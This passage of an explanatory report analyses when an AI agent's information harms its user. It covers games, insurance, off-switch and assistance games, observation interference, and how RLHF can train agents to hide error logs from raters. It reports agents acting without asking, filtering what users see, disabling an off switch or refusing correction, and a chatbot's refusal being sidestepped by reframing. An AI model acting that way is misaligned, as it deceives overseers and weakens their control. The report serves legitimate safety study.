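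Without an agent, she has an even chance of losing 10 if she guesses. Guessing gives her −4 on average if he chooses L and −3 if he chooses R, while declining gives her 1 or 3 respectively. She therefore declines whatever she expects him to do. He can work this out, so he chooses R, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 3.

Now the agent sees the state and can tell her privately. Whichever move her opponent makes, she gets 1 more by guessing correctly than by declining, so the agent tells her the state and she guesses. Her opponent can't hear the message, but he knows she will receive it. When she guesses correctly, he gets 1 from L and nothing from R, so he switches to L. Against L, she gets 2 with the message and only 1 without it, so the agent still does best to inform her, but she ends up with 2 instead of 3.

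The message itself raises her payoff by 1, but his switch lowers it by 2. He gets 1 in both versions of the game, so nobody gains from the agent.

An agent does no damage if it is too unreliable for the user to follow. Suppose it names the right state with probability r. If her opponent chooses R, following the agent's advice is worth 14r − 10 to her and declining is worth 3, so following is better only if r is above 13/14, or about 93 per cent. If he chooses L, the threshold is about 92 per cent. When the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, she ignores it, her opponent chooses R and she gets 3. When it is right 95 per cent of the time, she follows it, he chooses L and she gets 1.4.

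### Public proof that exposes the user

In the other example, the user is equally likely to be strong or weak. Her opponent chooses how hard to attack, and she makes no choice, so the agent can affect her only through what the opponent learns.

| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong user | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak user | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

When there is no agent, he expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from holding back, so he makes a minor attack. She gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

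The agent sees whether she is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. If the agent always stayed silent, her opponent would keep to the minor attack and she would still get 2. But when she is strong, the agent can get her 3 by proving it, because her opponent will then hold back. He knows this, so if he hears nothing, he concludes that she is weak and makes a major attack. When she is weak, the agent can't prevent this, because proving her weakness would bring the same attack. Her expected payoff is ½ × 3 − ½ × 10 = −3.5, compared with 2 without the agent.

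In this game, the agent's ability to supply verifiable evidence hurts the user, although it would normally make the agent's advice more trustworthy. The size of the loss comes from the −10 that Mattsson and colleagues chose for a weak user under a major attack, but the reasoning would be the same with a smaller penalty.

The outcome depends heavily on the probability e that a strong user's agent has proof of her strength. When e is below 1, silence could come from a strong user whose agent has no proof. A major attack is the opponent's better choice only if the probability that a silent user is strong is below 1/4, which requires e to be above 2/3. If e is 0.6, he answers silence with a minor attack, and the user's average payoff is 2.3, more than she would get with no agent. If e is 0.7, he answers silence with a major attack, and her average payoff drops to about −4 because strong users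 without proof now suffer the major attack too.

### Why private information is safe when interests are purely opposed

Neither of these games is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one party's gain is always the other's loss, and private information cannot hurt the person who holds it. The user's equilibrium payoff in such a game is the most she can guarantee herself against every possible reply:

value = max over her strategies of (min over his strategies of her expected payoff)

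Private information gives the user new strategies, because her action can now depend on what she has learned, and she can still use her old ones by ignoring it. The highest payoff she can guarantee herself therefore cannot fall. This holds whether or not her opponent knows about the agent, because the guarantee already allows for the reply that hurts her most.

The private-message game also has such a guarantee, and the agent raises it from 1, which the user can get by declining, to 2. But she was getting 3 without the agent, because R suited her opponent as well as her, and the agent removed his reason to choose it. If his payoffs were the negatives of hers, he would choose L even without the agent, and the agent would raise her payoff from 1 to 2. In the game with the strong and weak user, the same change would make him launch a major attack in every case, and she would get −5 on average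 with or without the agent.

The zero-sum result also requires the two sides to start with the same beliefs about the state, as Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) point out in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*. If they don't, a user may be profiting from her opponent's mistaken beliefs, and he may change his behaviour once he knows she is informed. The paper's examples of harmful information include games in which the players mainly want to coordinate.

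Shared interests can also remove the danger. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002), in *Positive Value of Information in Games*, show that more information benefits everyone if a single outcome is best for all the players. They compare this outcome, which is an equilibrium, with the equilibria the players could reach with less information. If the opponent in the private-message game received the same payoffs as the user, he would choose R, and the agent would raise her payoff from 3 to 4.

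### When the agent's advice is open to everyone

The zero-sum guarantee covers information that only the user receives. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, the user and another person each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1. If exactly one of them picks the right place, that person keeps it all. Otherwise each gets ½. Without advice, each expects ½. If an agent privately tells the user where the treasure is, she always finds it and shares it only half the time, so she expects ¾. If the agent announces the place publicly, both go there and each gets ½.

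Public advice can still help if the agent chooses what to announce. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game with four equally likely states. In two of them only the user's action matters, and in the other two only her opponent's does. If the agent announces every state, each side wins in the states it controls, so she gets ½, the same as with no advice. If the agent announces only the states that she controls, she wins those. In the others, her opponent can infer from the agent's silence that he controls the outcome, but not which of his two actions wins, so she still expects ½ there and gets ¾ overall.

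A chatbot that anyone can question is close to a public adviser. Mattsson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help plan ways of making a coworker unhappy, but described the likely tactics when the person asking claimed to fear such treatment. An aggressor could ask the second question instead. Mattsson and colleagues prove a general version of this for almost all zero-sum games between parties with limited computing ability. If the opponent can compute anything the user can, as well as some standard linear algebra, then public advice that always lets her work out her best strategy also lets him work out his. If his mistakes had been hurting him more than hers were hurting her, the advice leaves her worse off.

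### Information that destroys an insurance contract

The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention in 1960 to the idea that knowledge can be a disadvantage, as Mattsson and colleagues note. One of his examples is a firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency. The firm can then no longer hear its debtors' pleas or threats, which gives them less reason to make any. An AI agent that read and summarized every message from the debtors would undo this advantage. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) also note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that when moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the second mover. For example, if a market has room for only one seller and the user's agent would report a rival's entry, the rival can enter early and count on the user to stay out.

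The same thing can happen in insurance, where no opponent wants to hurt the user. Suppose she has $100,000 and a one-in-four chance of losing $64,000. Her utility is the square root of her wealth in thousands, a common way to represent someone who dislikes risk. Uninsured, her expected utility is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 6 = 9, which is as good to her as $81,000 for certain. If she buys full cover for $17,000, she has $83,000 for certain. The average loss is $16,000, so the insurer earns $1,000 on average and both gain.

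Suppose she has an agent that can tell her, before she buys, whether the loss will occur. She would buy cover only if the loss were coming, so the insurer would pay out $64,000 on every policy it sold her. An insurer that knows about the agent would have to charge at least $64,000, which would make the policy useless. She is left with a gamble worth $81,000 to her instead of a certain $83,000. Telling the insurer as well would not help, because the insurer would refuse cover when the loss was coming and she would have no reason to buy it otherwise.

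*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) identified the public form of this problem, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect. If people learn the state of the world before they trade, they can no longer share its risk. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. In the insurance example, the user would pay up to $2,000.

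In one of his numerical examples, a person who alone learns the coming harvest can trade at the old prices, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at the same time, prices adjust immediately and expected utility stays at 9.54. A user who estimates an agent's value as if only she had one may therefore expect too much when everyone has one.

Hirshleifer also explained why this doesn't apply to all early information. When people can use public news to change what they produce, the gain may outweigh the lost opportunity to share risk. The same is true for the insured user if she can act on a warning. If the agent's forecast let her save at least $5,500 of the $64,000, she would be better off with the agent and no insurance than with insurance and no agent.

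An insurer that uses an informant has a similar problem. In *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, Milchtaich (2026) analyses a client who knows that an insurer has investigated his risk but doesn't know what it found. He treats an offer of cover as good news about his own risk, so he is willing to pay less for it. As a result, the insurer cannot raise its expected profit by buying the information.

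### Who profits from harmful information

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an informed outsider, called a maven, who does not play in a game but can pass information to its players. The paper defines the set of outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to pass on, and uses this set to derive a formula for the value of the maven's information. In the private-message game, the user would get 2 if an outsider publicly promised to inform her and 3 if the outsider publicly promised to stay silent, so she would pay up to 1 for silence.

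Milchtaich shows how a seller of information could exploit this. Two investors each choose one of two firms, only one of which will succeed. The successful firm yields a profit of 1, which the investors split if both chose it. With no information, each picks at random, and at least one of them finds the successful firm three times in four, so their expected joint profit is ¾. Now the seller publishes a hint that is right two times in three. Both investors follow it into the same firm, and their expected joint profit falls to ⅔. If they knew which firm would succeed, their joint profit would be 1. The hint therefore raises the amount they would together pay to find out from ¼ to ⅓.

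Milchtaich proves that the seller never gains more from such free information than the buyer loses from it before any purchase. The trick therefore can't work on someone who decides alone, because free information never lowers her expected payoff. The trick also works only if the investors can't refuse the hint, which is why the seller publishes it. The threat of publishing may be enough to make them pay.

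### What happens when each condition is removed

In the two attack games and the insurance case, the user loses because others know about the agent and she cannot commit herself or the agent to staying silent. The table shows the results when each of these conditions is removed separately. The insurance column gives the certain wealth, in thousands of dollars, that she would value as much as her actual position.

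| | Private message | Proof of strength | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3 | 2 | 83 |
| Others know about the agent | 2 | −3.5 | 81 |
| Others are unaware of the agent | 4 | 2.5 | 95.6 |
| Others know, but silence is binding | 3 | 2 | 83 |

If her opponent doesn't know about the agent in the private-message game, he still chooses R, and she guesses correctly and gets 4. In the strength game, an unsuspecting opponent doesn't treat silence as a sign of weakness, so a weak user keeps her 2 and a strong one gets 3. In the insurance case, she pays $17,000 for cover only when she is about to lose $64,000. She gains at the expense of the insurer, which loses $11,750 on average.

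When others know about the agent but it has made a binding commitment to stay silent, the user gets exactly what she would get without the agent. The harm comes from the agent's freedom to speak whenever speaking would help her, so Mattsson and colleagues also read their two examples as showing the value of commitment.

The remaining condition is that the parties' interests are only partly opposed. When they were purely opposed, the agent raised the user's payoff in the private-message game and left it unchanged in the strength game. The insurance case can't be checked this way, because parties with purely opposed interests would have no contract to lose.

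### Can a user credibly promise not to consult her agent?

A promise not to consult the agent helps the user only if others believe it. In the private-message game, let q be the probability her opponent assigns to her being informed. His expected payoff is q from L and 1 − q from R, so he chooses L when q is above ½. If she has given up the agent but he still thinks she probably has it, he chooses L, she declines to guess, and she gets 1 instead of the 2 she would have got by keeping the agent.

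If he believes her promise not to consult the agent, she can get 4 instead of 3 by consulting it secretly. A user who intends to cheat would make the same promise as one who doesn't, so he can't tell from the promise alone whether she will keep it. This is a serious problem because most people can question an AI agent on a phone in a few seconds without anyone else seeing.

People seem to understand that being seen not to know something can help them. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired laboratory participants and showed them two games. Each participant then chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game they were playing. Before play began, the experimenters told each participant what the other had chosen. The participants recognized that declining the information could lead the other person to play more cooperatively, and their tendency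 to decline it was consistent with rational behaviour. But the experimenters disclosed and enforced these choices, whereas a user who says she hasn't asked her agent for information has nobody to confirm this or hold her to it.

The user may be able to bind herself by attaching a penalty to an action that others can see. In the private-message game, only an informed user would risk a guess, so her guess reveals that she has consulted the agent. If she signs a contract to pay a penalty of more than 1 whenever she guesses, she no longer gains from consulting it. Her opponent can then safely choose R, and she gets 3 without ever paying the penalty. A similar penalty for publishing proof of strength would restore her payoff of 2 in the strength game.

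This doesn't work for insurance, because a purchase looks the same whether or not she knows that a loss is coming. She could instead buy the policy first and consult the agent afterwards. Hirshleifer similarly found that people have no reason to object to public news if they have already traded to the position they want. The insurer would still need to know that she had not asked earlier, which is easier to establish for a single test at a clinic than for an assistant that reads her messages and health data all the time.

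The company that provides the agent might be better placed to make the promise, since it controls what the agent can do and deals with many people. In the strength game, a user who doesn't yet know whether she is strong would prefer an agent that can never publish proof, because her expected payoff is 2 with that restriction and −3.5 without it. But once she learns that she is strong, she would gain by switching to a provider without the restriction. Mattsson and colleagues similarly point out that competition discourages deliberately imperfect advice, because such advice makes an AI system less valuable to legitimate users. A provider's promise would therefore have to bind users before they knew which kind they were, and others would have to be able to check that no second agent was available.

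### A new agent that nobody uses

In the examples so far, the user's opponent or insurer reacts to an agent that she might use. An agent can also change her payoff when nobody uses it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call this *The Poisoned Apple Effect*. They simulate two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to bargain or trade for them. A regulator sets the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange written messages, to get the fairest or most efficient outcome.

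The data come from more than 80,000 simulated games between 13 models released in 2024 and early 2025. Shapira and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each pair of models would do under each set of rules, then calculated which models Alice and Bob would choose in equilibrium. They added one model to those available, let the regulator choose again, and compared the results.

In the main example, Alice and Bob are dividing a sum of money and can choose among four models. The regulator picks the fairest rules, which allow written messages and hide each side's cost of delay from the other. Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both may use. Under the existing rules, she would use it, raising her payoff to 0.51 and cutting Bob's to 0.40. To limit the unfairness, the regulator switches to rules that ban messages and reveal each side's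 cost of delay. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. Bob can't protect himself by refusing to use the new model, because the regulator is reacting to what Alice could do with it.

Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such comparisons. Adding a model often raised one person's payoff and lowered the other's, and in about a third of those cases neither person used the new model. In roughly 40 per cent of cases, keeping the old rules left the regulator with a worse result on its own measure than before the release.

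These figures describe calculated choices, since no regulator or human bargainer took part. Bob's loss of 0.04 is also small for a difference between regression estimates. Under a given set of rules, the paper's regression formula adds the same amount to every pair of models. If the estimates came from that formula alone, Alice and Bob would choose the same models under all rules, but their choices change with the rules in the main example. The estimates must therefore depend on something missing from the printed formula, which makes the size and frequency of the effect hard to check.

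## When user and agent share a goal but see different things

In the private-message game, an agent with exactly the user's goals still lowered her payoff because her opponent reacted to it. Even without an opponent, the user and the agent may each know something the other does not. Can private information still leave her worse off if they share the same goals?

The usual model of this situation is an assistance game. The user and the agent both receive the user's payoff, but at the start only the user knows what she values, and the agent has to infer it from what she does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a recent system, AssistanceZero, that plays such a game in Minecraft, where the user has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

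### An agent that is unsure what the user wants

The simplest assistance game is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*. The agent is considering an action worth U to the user. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off. Switching off is worth 0 to her. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability for each possible value.

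Suppose the agent thinks U is 4 with probability 3/4 and −4 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because the user allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it is worth −4. If a(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the agent's gain from waiting, compared with its next best move, is

E[U × a(U)] − max(E[U], 0)

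If the user never makes mistakes, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the theorem about free information applied to the agent, since the user's decision is a free signal of what she wants.

The result weakens if the user makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 3 − 4ε, so the agent should act at once when she is wrong more than one time in four. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether the agent should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the user's.

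A designer could make the agent defer more by making it less certain of the user's wishes than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They assume that the user's decision about whether to switch the agent off is its only source of information about what she wants. An agent with another source might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide.

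### When each of them sees part of the state

In the off-switch game, the user knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job that suits either the old version ("legacy" code) or the new one ("modern" code), and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

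| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code merely fails on the new one.

If the agent always asks before running the code, the user learns nothing about the code's type. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Her expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1, the same as if she had the code but no agent to check it.

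The agent can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0.

| Rule | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent makes every decision | 0.5 |
| The agent always asks | 1 |
| The agent runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Full information | 2 |

The whole gain of 0.75 over always asking comes from legacy code on version 1.0. In that case the code is worth 3, but the user would have refused it if asked, because she couldn't rule out that it was modern code. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. The best agent for this user therefore sometimes acts without her permission, even though they share a goal and she never makes a mistake.

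They also prove that if one party already knows everything the other's observations reveal about the state, it can make every decision without loss. An agent that knows everything the user knows therefore never needs to ask her. If instead the user knows everything the agent knows, as in the original off-switch game, the agent can always ask.

It might seem to follow that an agent will ask more often as the user learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely:

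| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses the code on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and approves it on 2.0. The agent's best rule is to ask every time, and her expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she can approve type B code on version 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0. The agent now does best to ask about type B code and run type A code without asking. Her expected payoff rises to 4/3, but she makes only half as many decisions.

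Giving the agent less information can also make it ask the user less often. In another of their examples, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a user's code. Fixing them is always worthwhile for a novice, but for an expert only when there are many bugs. An agent that can distinguish between few, some and many bugs asks the user unless there are many. An agent that cannot tell some from many asks only when there are few, and the user's payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

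### What the user can infer from a request

A user who knows the agent's rule can learn something from being asked. In the file-deletion example, a request means that the code is modern. Knowing this makes her more confident but doesn't change her answer.

In an example from Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the inference changes the outcome. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Pulling the item is worth 430 to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The robot can detect the weak bracket, but the operator can't. The robot can carry out the task or ask first, which lowers the payoff by 100, but it can't cancel the task on its own.

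An operator who knows that the robot asks only when the bracket is weak will stop the task whenever it asks. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. If she treats the request as routine, she relies on her prior, which gives the task an expected payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and approves it. The robot can foresee this, so when the bracket is weak it goes ahead without asking, to save the cost of asking, and topples the stack. Her average payoff is then 49, the same as if neither of them could detect the fault.

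Such an operator would do better if the racks were slightly more dangerous. If 35 per cent of the brackets were weak, the task would be worth −14.5 to her on average, so she would refuse whenever the robot asked. The robot would then ask whenever it found a weak bracket, and her payoff would rise to 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5.

Tong shows that repetition can also solve the problem. A sound rack never drops its load, so the first accident reveals the fault, though only after the damage is done. The robot could also accept the loss from asking once, even though it expected her to approve, if it expected her to take the hint the next time.

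### Why more information cannot lower the best joint payoff

When the user and the agent have the same payoff and use the best possible pair of strategies, giving either of them more information never leaves the user worse off. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) proved in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*. Bassan and colleagues have a similar result for games in which one outcome is best for everyone. This holds because better-informed parties can always add noise to their own observations and then act as they would have before. Green's adviser could also have ignored its follow-up test, but it gained by using the result against the user, which an agent with the same payoff as the user has no reason to do.

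For the theorem to hold, "more informative" must mean that each party's old observation is a noisy version of that party's own new one. The two parties may coordinate the noise through a shared coin toss, but the noise added to one party's observation must not depend on what the other has seen.

An example from Garber and colleagues shows how a user and agent can do better when they know less between them. The state consists of two digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting yields 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. If the user sees one digit and the agent sees the other, their best average payoff is 3/4. Now suppose the agent sees nothing and the user learns only whether the digits differ. Together they know less, since nobody knows either digit, but the user has the one fact she needs to decide when to act, and the average payoff rises to 1.

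The theorem also compares only the best pairs of strategies, which the user and agent may not find. Garber and colleagues prove that finding them is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on large problems. The two could also settle on a worse pair. If the file-deletion user refused every request, the agent's best reply would be to run legacy code at once and never run modern code. She would then get 0.5, half her payoff without an agent. Neither could gain by changing strategy alone, because the agent never asks and she would refuse if it did. This equilibrium is fragile, because if the agent ever asked by accident, no single belief about the code would justify refusing on both versions. But while it lasts, the user is worse off than with no agent even though their interests don't conflict, which could not happen if the agent had to ask before acting.

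### A user who learns more and does worse

Many people would not work out what an agent's request implies. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who can't coordinate beforehand tend to think only one or two steps ahead, so they also study a user who answers every request as if the agent had chosen at random when to ask.

The agent knows that she behaves this way and does its best for her. Making the agent better informed can't hurt such a user, because her behaviour is fixed and the agent is in effect a lone decision maker. But she can do worse when she herself learns more. In their example, she faces one of three situations and the agent sees whether condition A or B holds. All six combinations are equally likely, and the action pays as follows:

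| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the user can recognize situation 3 but can't tell situations 1 and 2 apart. In those two situations the action is worth 1/4 on average, so she approves it. The agent asks under A and switches itself off under B, so the action goes ahead only when it is worth taking. Her expected payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

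If she can also tell the first two situations apart, she refuses in situation 2, where the action is worth −½ on average. Refusing is a mistake under A, where the action is worth 2. The agent can't tell her that she is making a mistake, and the best it can do is ask every time. The action goes ahead only in situation 1, and her payoff is 1/3.

| | She can tell 1 from 2 | She cannot |
|---|---|---|
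| No agent | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent, and she draws no inferences | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent, and she draws inferences | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A user who understood the agent's rule would take a request as proof of A and approve in both situations, so the extra detail would not harm her. The user who draws no inferences is worse off than if she had the same agent and knew less, but she never does worse than with no agent, because the agent can always leave the decision to her by asking.

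### Why a helpful agent might hide things from the user

If a user does worse with more detail, an agent that shares her goal has a reason to keep the detail from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. By their definition, an agent interferes with the user's observations if it could have shown her more without changing the other effects of its actions.

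An agent with nothing private to convey often has the opposite incentive, to let the user see more. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an agent installs some software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user must decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log she expects −½ from the experiment, so she doesn't run it. If the agent switches the log on first, she sees any error message, runs the experiment only if the installation worked, and gets ½ on average. They prove that an agent without private information never needs to interfere if the user plays her best strategy.

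Interference can become useful when the agent does have private information. In another example, a user asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. Only the agent knows which versions work with her other software, and all it can do is hide entries from the list, so it should hide the incompatible ones. If two of five versions are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 40 per cent of the time with the full list and always with the filtered one.

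Whether the filtered list is less informative depends on what the user knows about the agent. A user who doesn't know why entries are missing only loses facts, but one who knows the agent's rule can infer which versions are compatible, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, the agent's rule for choosing its actions. They prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the agent's policy does not interfere, even if some of its actions do.

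If the agent could tell her which versions are compatible, it would not need to hide any. Emmons and colleagues prove this for cases where communication is free and the agent can convey everything it knows. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

The agent may also interfere with what the user sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. If the agent makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, and the agent can use that information when it later schedules jobs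 for her.

A user who believed the display would be mistaken about what she was choosing and might end up with the wrong brand. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a user who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities, but this user takes the display at face value. She and the agent could avoid the interference by agreeing on a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines, though few people would think of that. If they could exchange messages freely, she could just tell the agent what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be a burden when there are many.

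Their remaining reason for interference does not require private information on either side. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The agent can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the right setting is worth x more to her than the wrong one, she picks it with probability

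1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the manual gives her 0.73 when the better setting is worth 1 and 6.99 when it is worth 7, or 3.86 on average. With the summary, she always thinks that 4 is at stake and chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, which gives her 3.93. The summary helps because it makes her careful even when little is at stake.

The gain is small and depends on how prone she is to mistakes. With β = 0.2, she gets 3.08 with the manual and 2.76 with the summary, because knowing when 7 is at stake now prevents larger losses. A user who never made mistakes would get 4 either way. So an agent that simplified every choice to help its user would sometimes make her choices worse.

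### How the incentive grows with what the agent knows

Emmons and colleagues also measured the incentive to interfere in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees only the first quality. The agent sees the second quality of some or all of the products and can hide products from her. She then chooses among the rest, picking better-looking products more often.

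Hiding products steers the user away from those the agent knows to be poor, but it also removes products she might have had good reason to choose. In simulations with 30,000 trials per setting, Emmons and colleagues found that when the agent had no private information, hiding products only did harm, and the harm grew with each product hidden. As the agent learned the second quality of more products, it became worthwhile to hide more of them, up to a point.

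One can calculate the averages exactly for a user who always picks the best-looking visible product. In this case, the agent hides the products with the lowest second quality, or random products if it sees nothing.

| Products hidden | Agent sees nothing | Agent sees all five second qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

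If the user could see both qualities of every product, she would average 1.48. The best filter therefore gives her a little over half of what she could gain from the agent's knowledge. Hiding four products amounts to choosing for her without using anything she knows.

The balance changes if the user chooses badly. In another simulation, the agent knew the second quality of only two products, and Emmons and colleagues varied how often the user made mistakes. When she chose almost at random, the agent did best to hide all but one product. This raised her average from 1.00, the result of picking at random, to about 1.21, even though the agent knew less about the products than she did. These results come from a formula for human error, so they are not evidence of how real shoppers would respond.

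### Less control without a lower payoff

In these examples, the agent bypasses the user or hides things from her because doing so raises her expected payoff. A user can therefore have less control without having a lower payoff. In the file-deletion example, she gives up half of the decisions and her expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.75. One time in four, the agent runs legacy code on version 2.0 and she loses 1, but she would have approved that code too if the agent had always asked her.

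Garber and colleagues give a reason to care about control anyway. The model's payoff may leave out part of what the user values. For example, if she dislikes the agent acting without asking, the best rule changes once each such occasion lowers her payoff by more than 1.5.

The agent may also be wrong about the user's payoffs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an agent with mistaken beliefs about the user's values or rationality may refuse correction even in an assistance game. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 wipes the user's disk, giving her a payoff of −20 instead of −1, and that she knows this but the agent does not. The agent still runs legacy code without asking, and her expected payoff is (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3. If the agent always asked, she would refuse on both versions and get 0, the same as with no agent. But when the agent is right about her payoffs, always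 asking lowers her expected payoff by 0.75.

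## How language-model agents come to slant or withhold what they know

So far, this report has taken the agent's preferences as given. A language model gets its preferences, in the limited sense used here, from its training and instructions, and neither necessarily favours the user. It can also leave out something the user needs even when nobody gains from the omission. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but most studies record only what the agent writes or recommends, not what the user ends up with.

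### Training on ratings from people who see only part of the work

Developers train many language models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This works as intended if raters can tell how good the work is, but an agent does much of its work in files, web pages and commands that raters never see.

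*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models what this kind of training rewards. Each course of events has a true value to the user, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log. The rater therefore judges it by its apparent value, which is the average true value of all the courses of events that might have produced that log, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the same events always produce the same log, training with unlimited comparisons selects the behaviour with the highest average apparent value, whatever its true value.

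When the apparent value is above the true value, the difference is the rater's overestimate. When it is below, the difference is the underestimate. Averaged over everything that might happen,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best for the user. In deceptive inflation, the agent raises the average overestimate and so looks better to the rater. In overjustification, the agent lowers the average underestimate, so the rater undervalues it less, but it lowers the true value in doing so.

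According to the theorem, if training selects behaviour that is not truly best, and would not have selected the behaviour that is, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation because the trained agent has a higher apparent value than the best agent but a lower true value, so the overestimate must be larger or the underestimate smaller than for the best agent.

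In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 to the user, and may then try to install CUDA. The total value to the user is 11 if CUDA works and −4 if it fails and the log shows the error. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worse for the user, at −5, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Doing nothing is worth 0.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of it in the log thinks there is an even chance that the agent hid a failure. The log then has an apparent value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 5 = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. In the table's second case, CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a log that omits it hides a failure.

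| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training teaches the agent to hide errors. The user gets 3 instead of 3.5, which is still better than having no agent. Hiding errors stops benefiting the agent only when the rater is more than 5/6 sure that a log with no reported errors omits a failure.

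The second rater is suspicious enough to prevent hiding, but the user does much worse. Although stopping would be best for her, it looks like a concealed failure, so training teaches the agent to make a nearly hopeless attempt and leave its errors visible. She gets −2.5, compared with 1 from an agent that stopped and 0 from no agent. Lang and colleagues show that if CUDA has some chance of working but less than one in three, no degree of suspicion makes training produce an agent that stops. Hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping, because it produces either the same log or a visible success.

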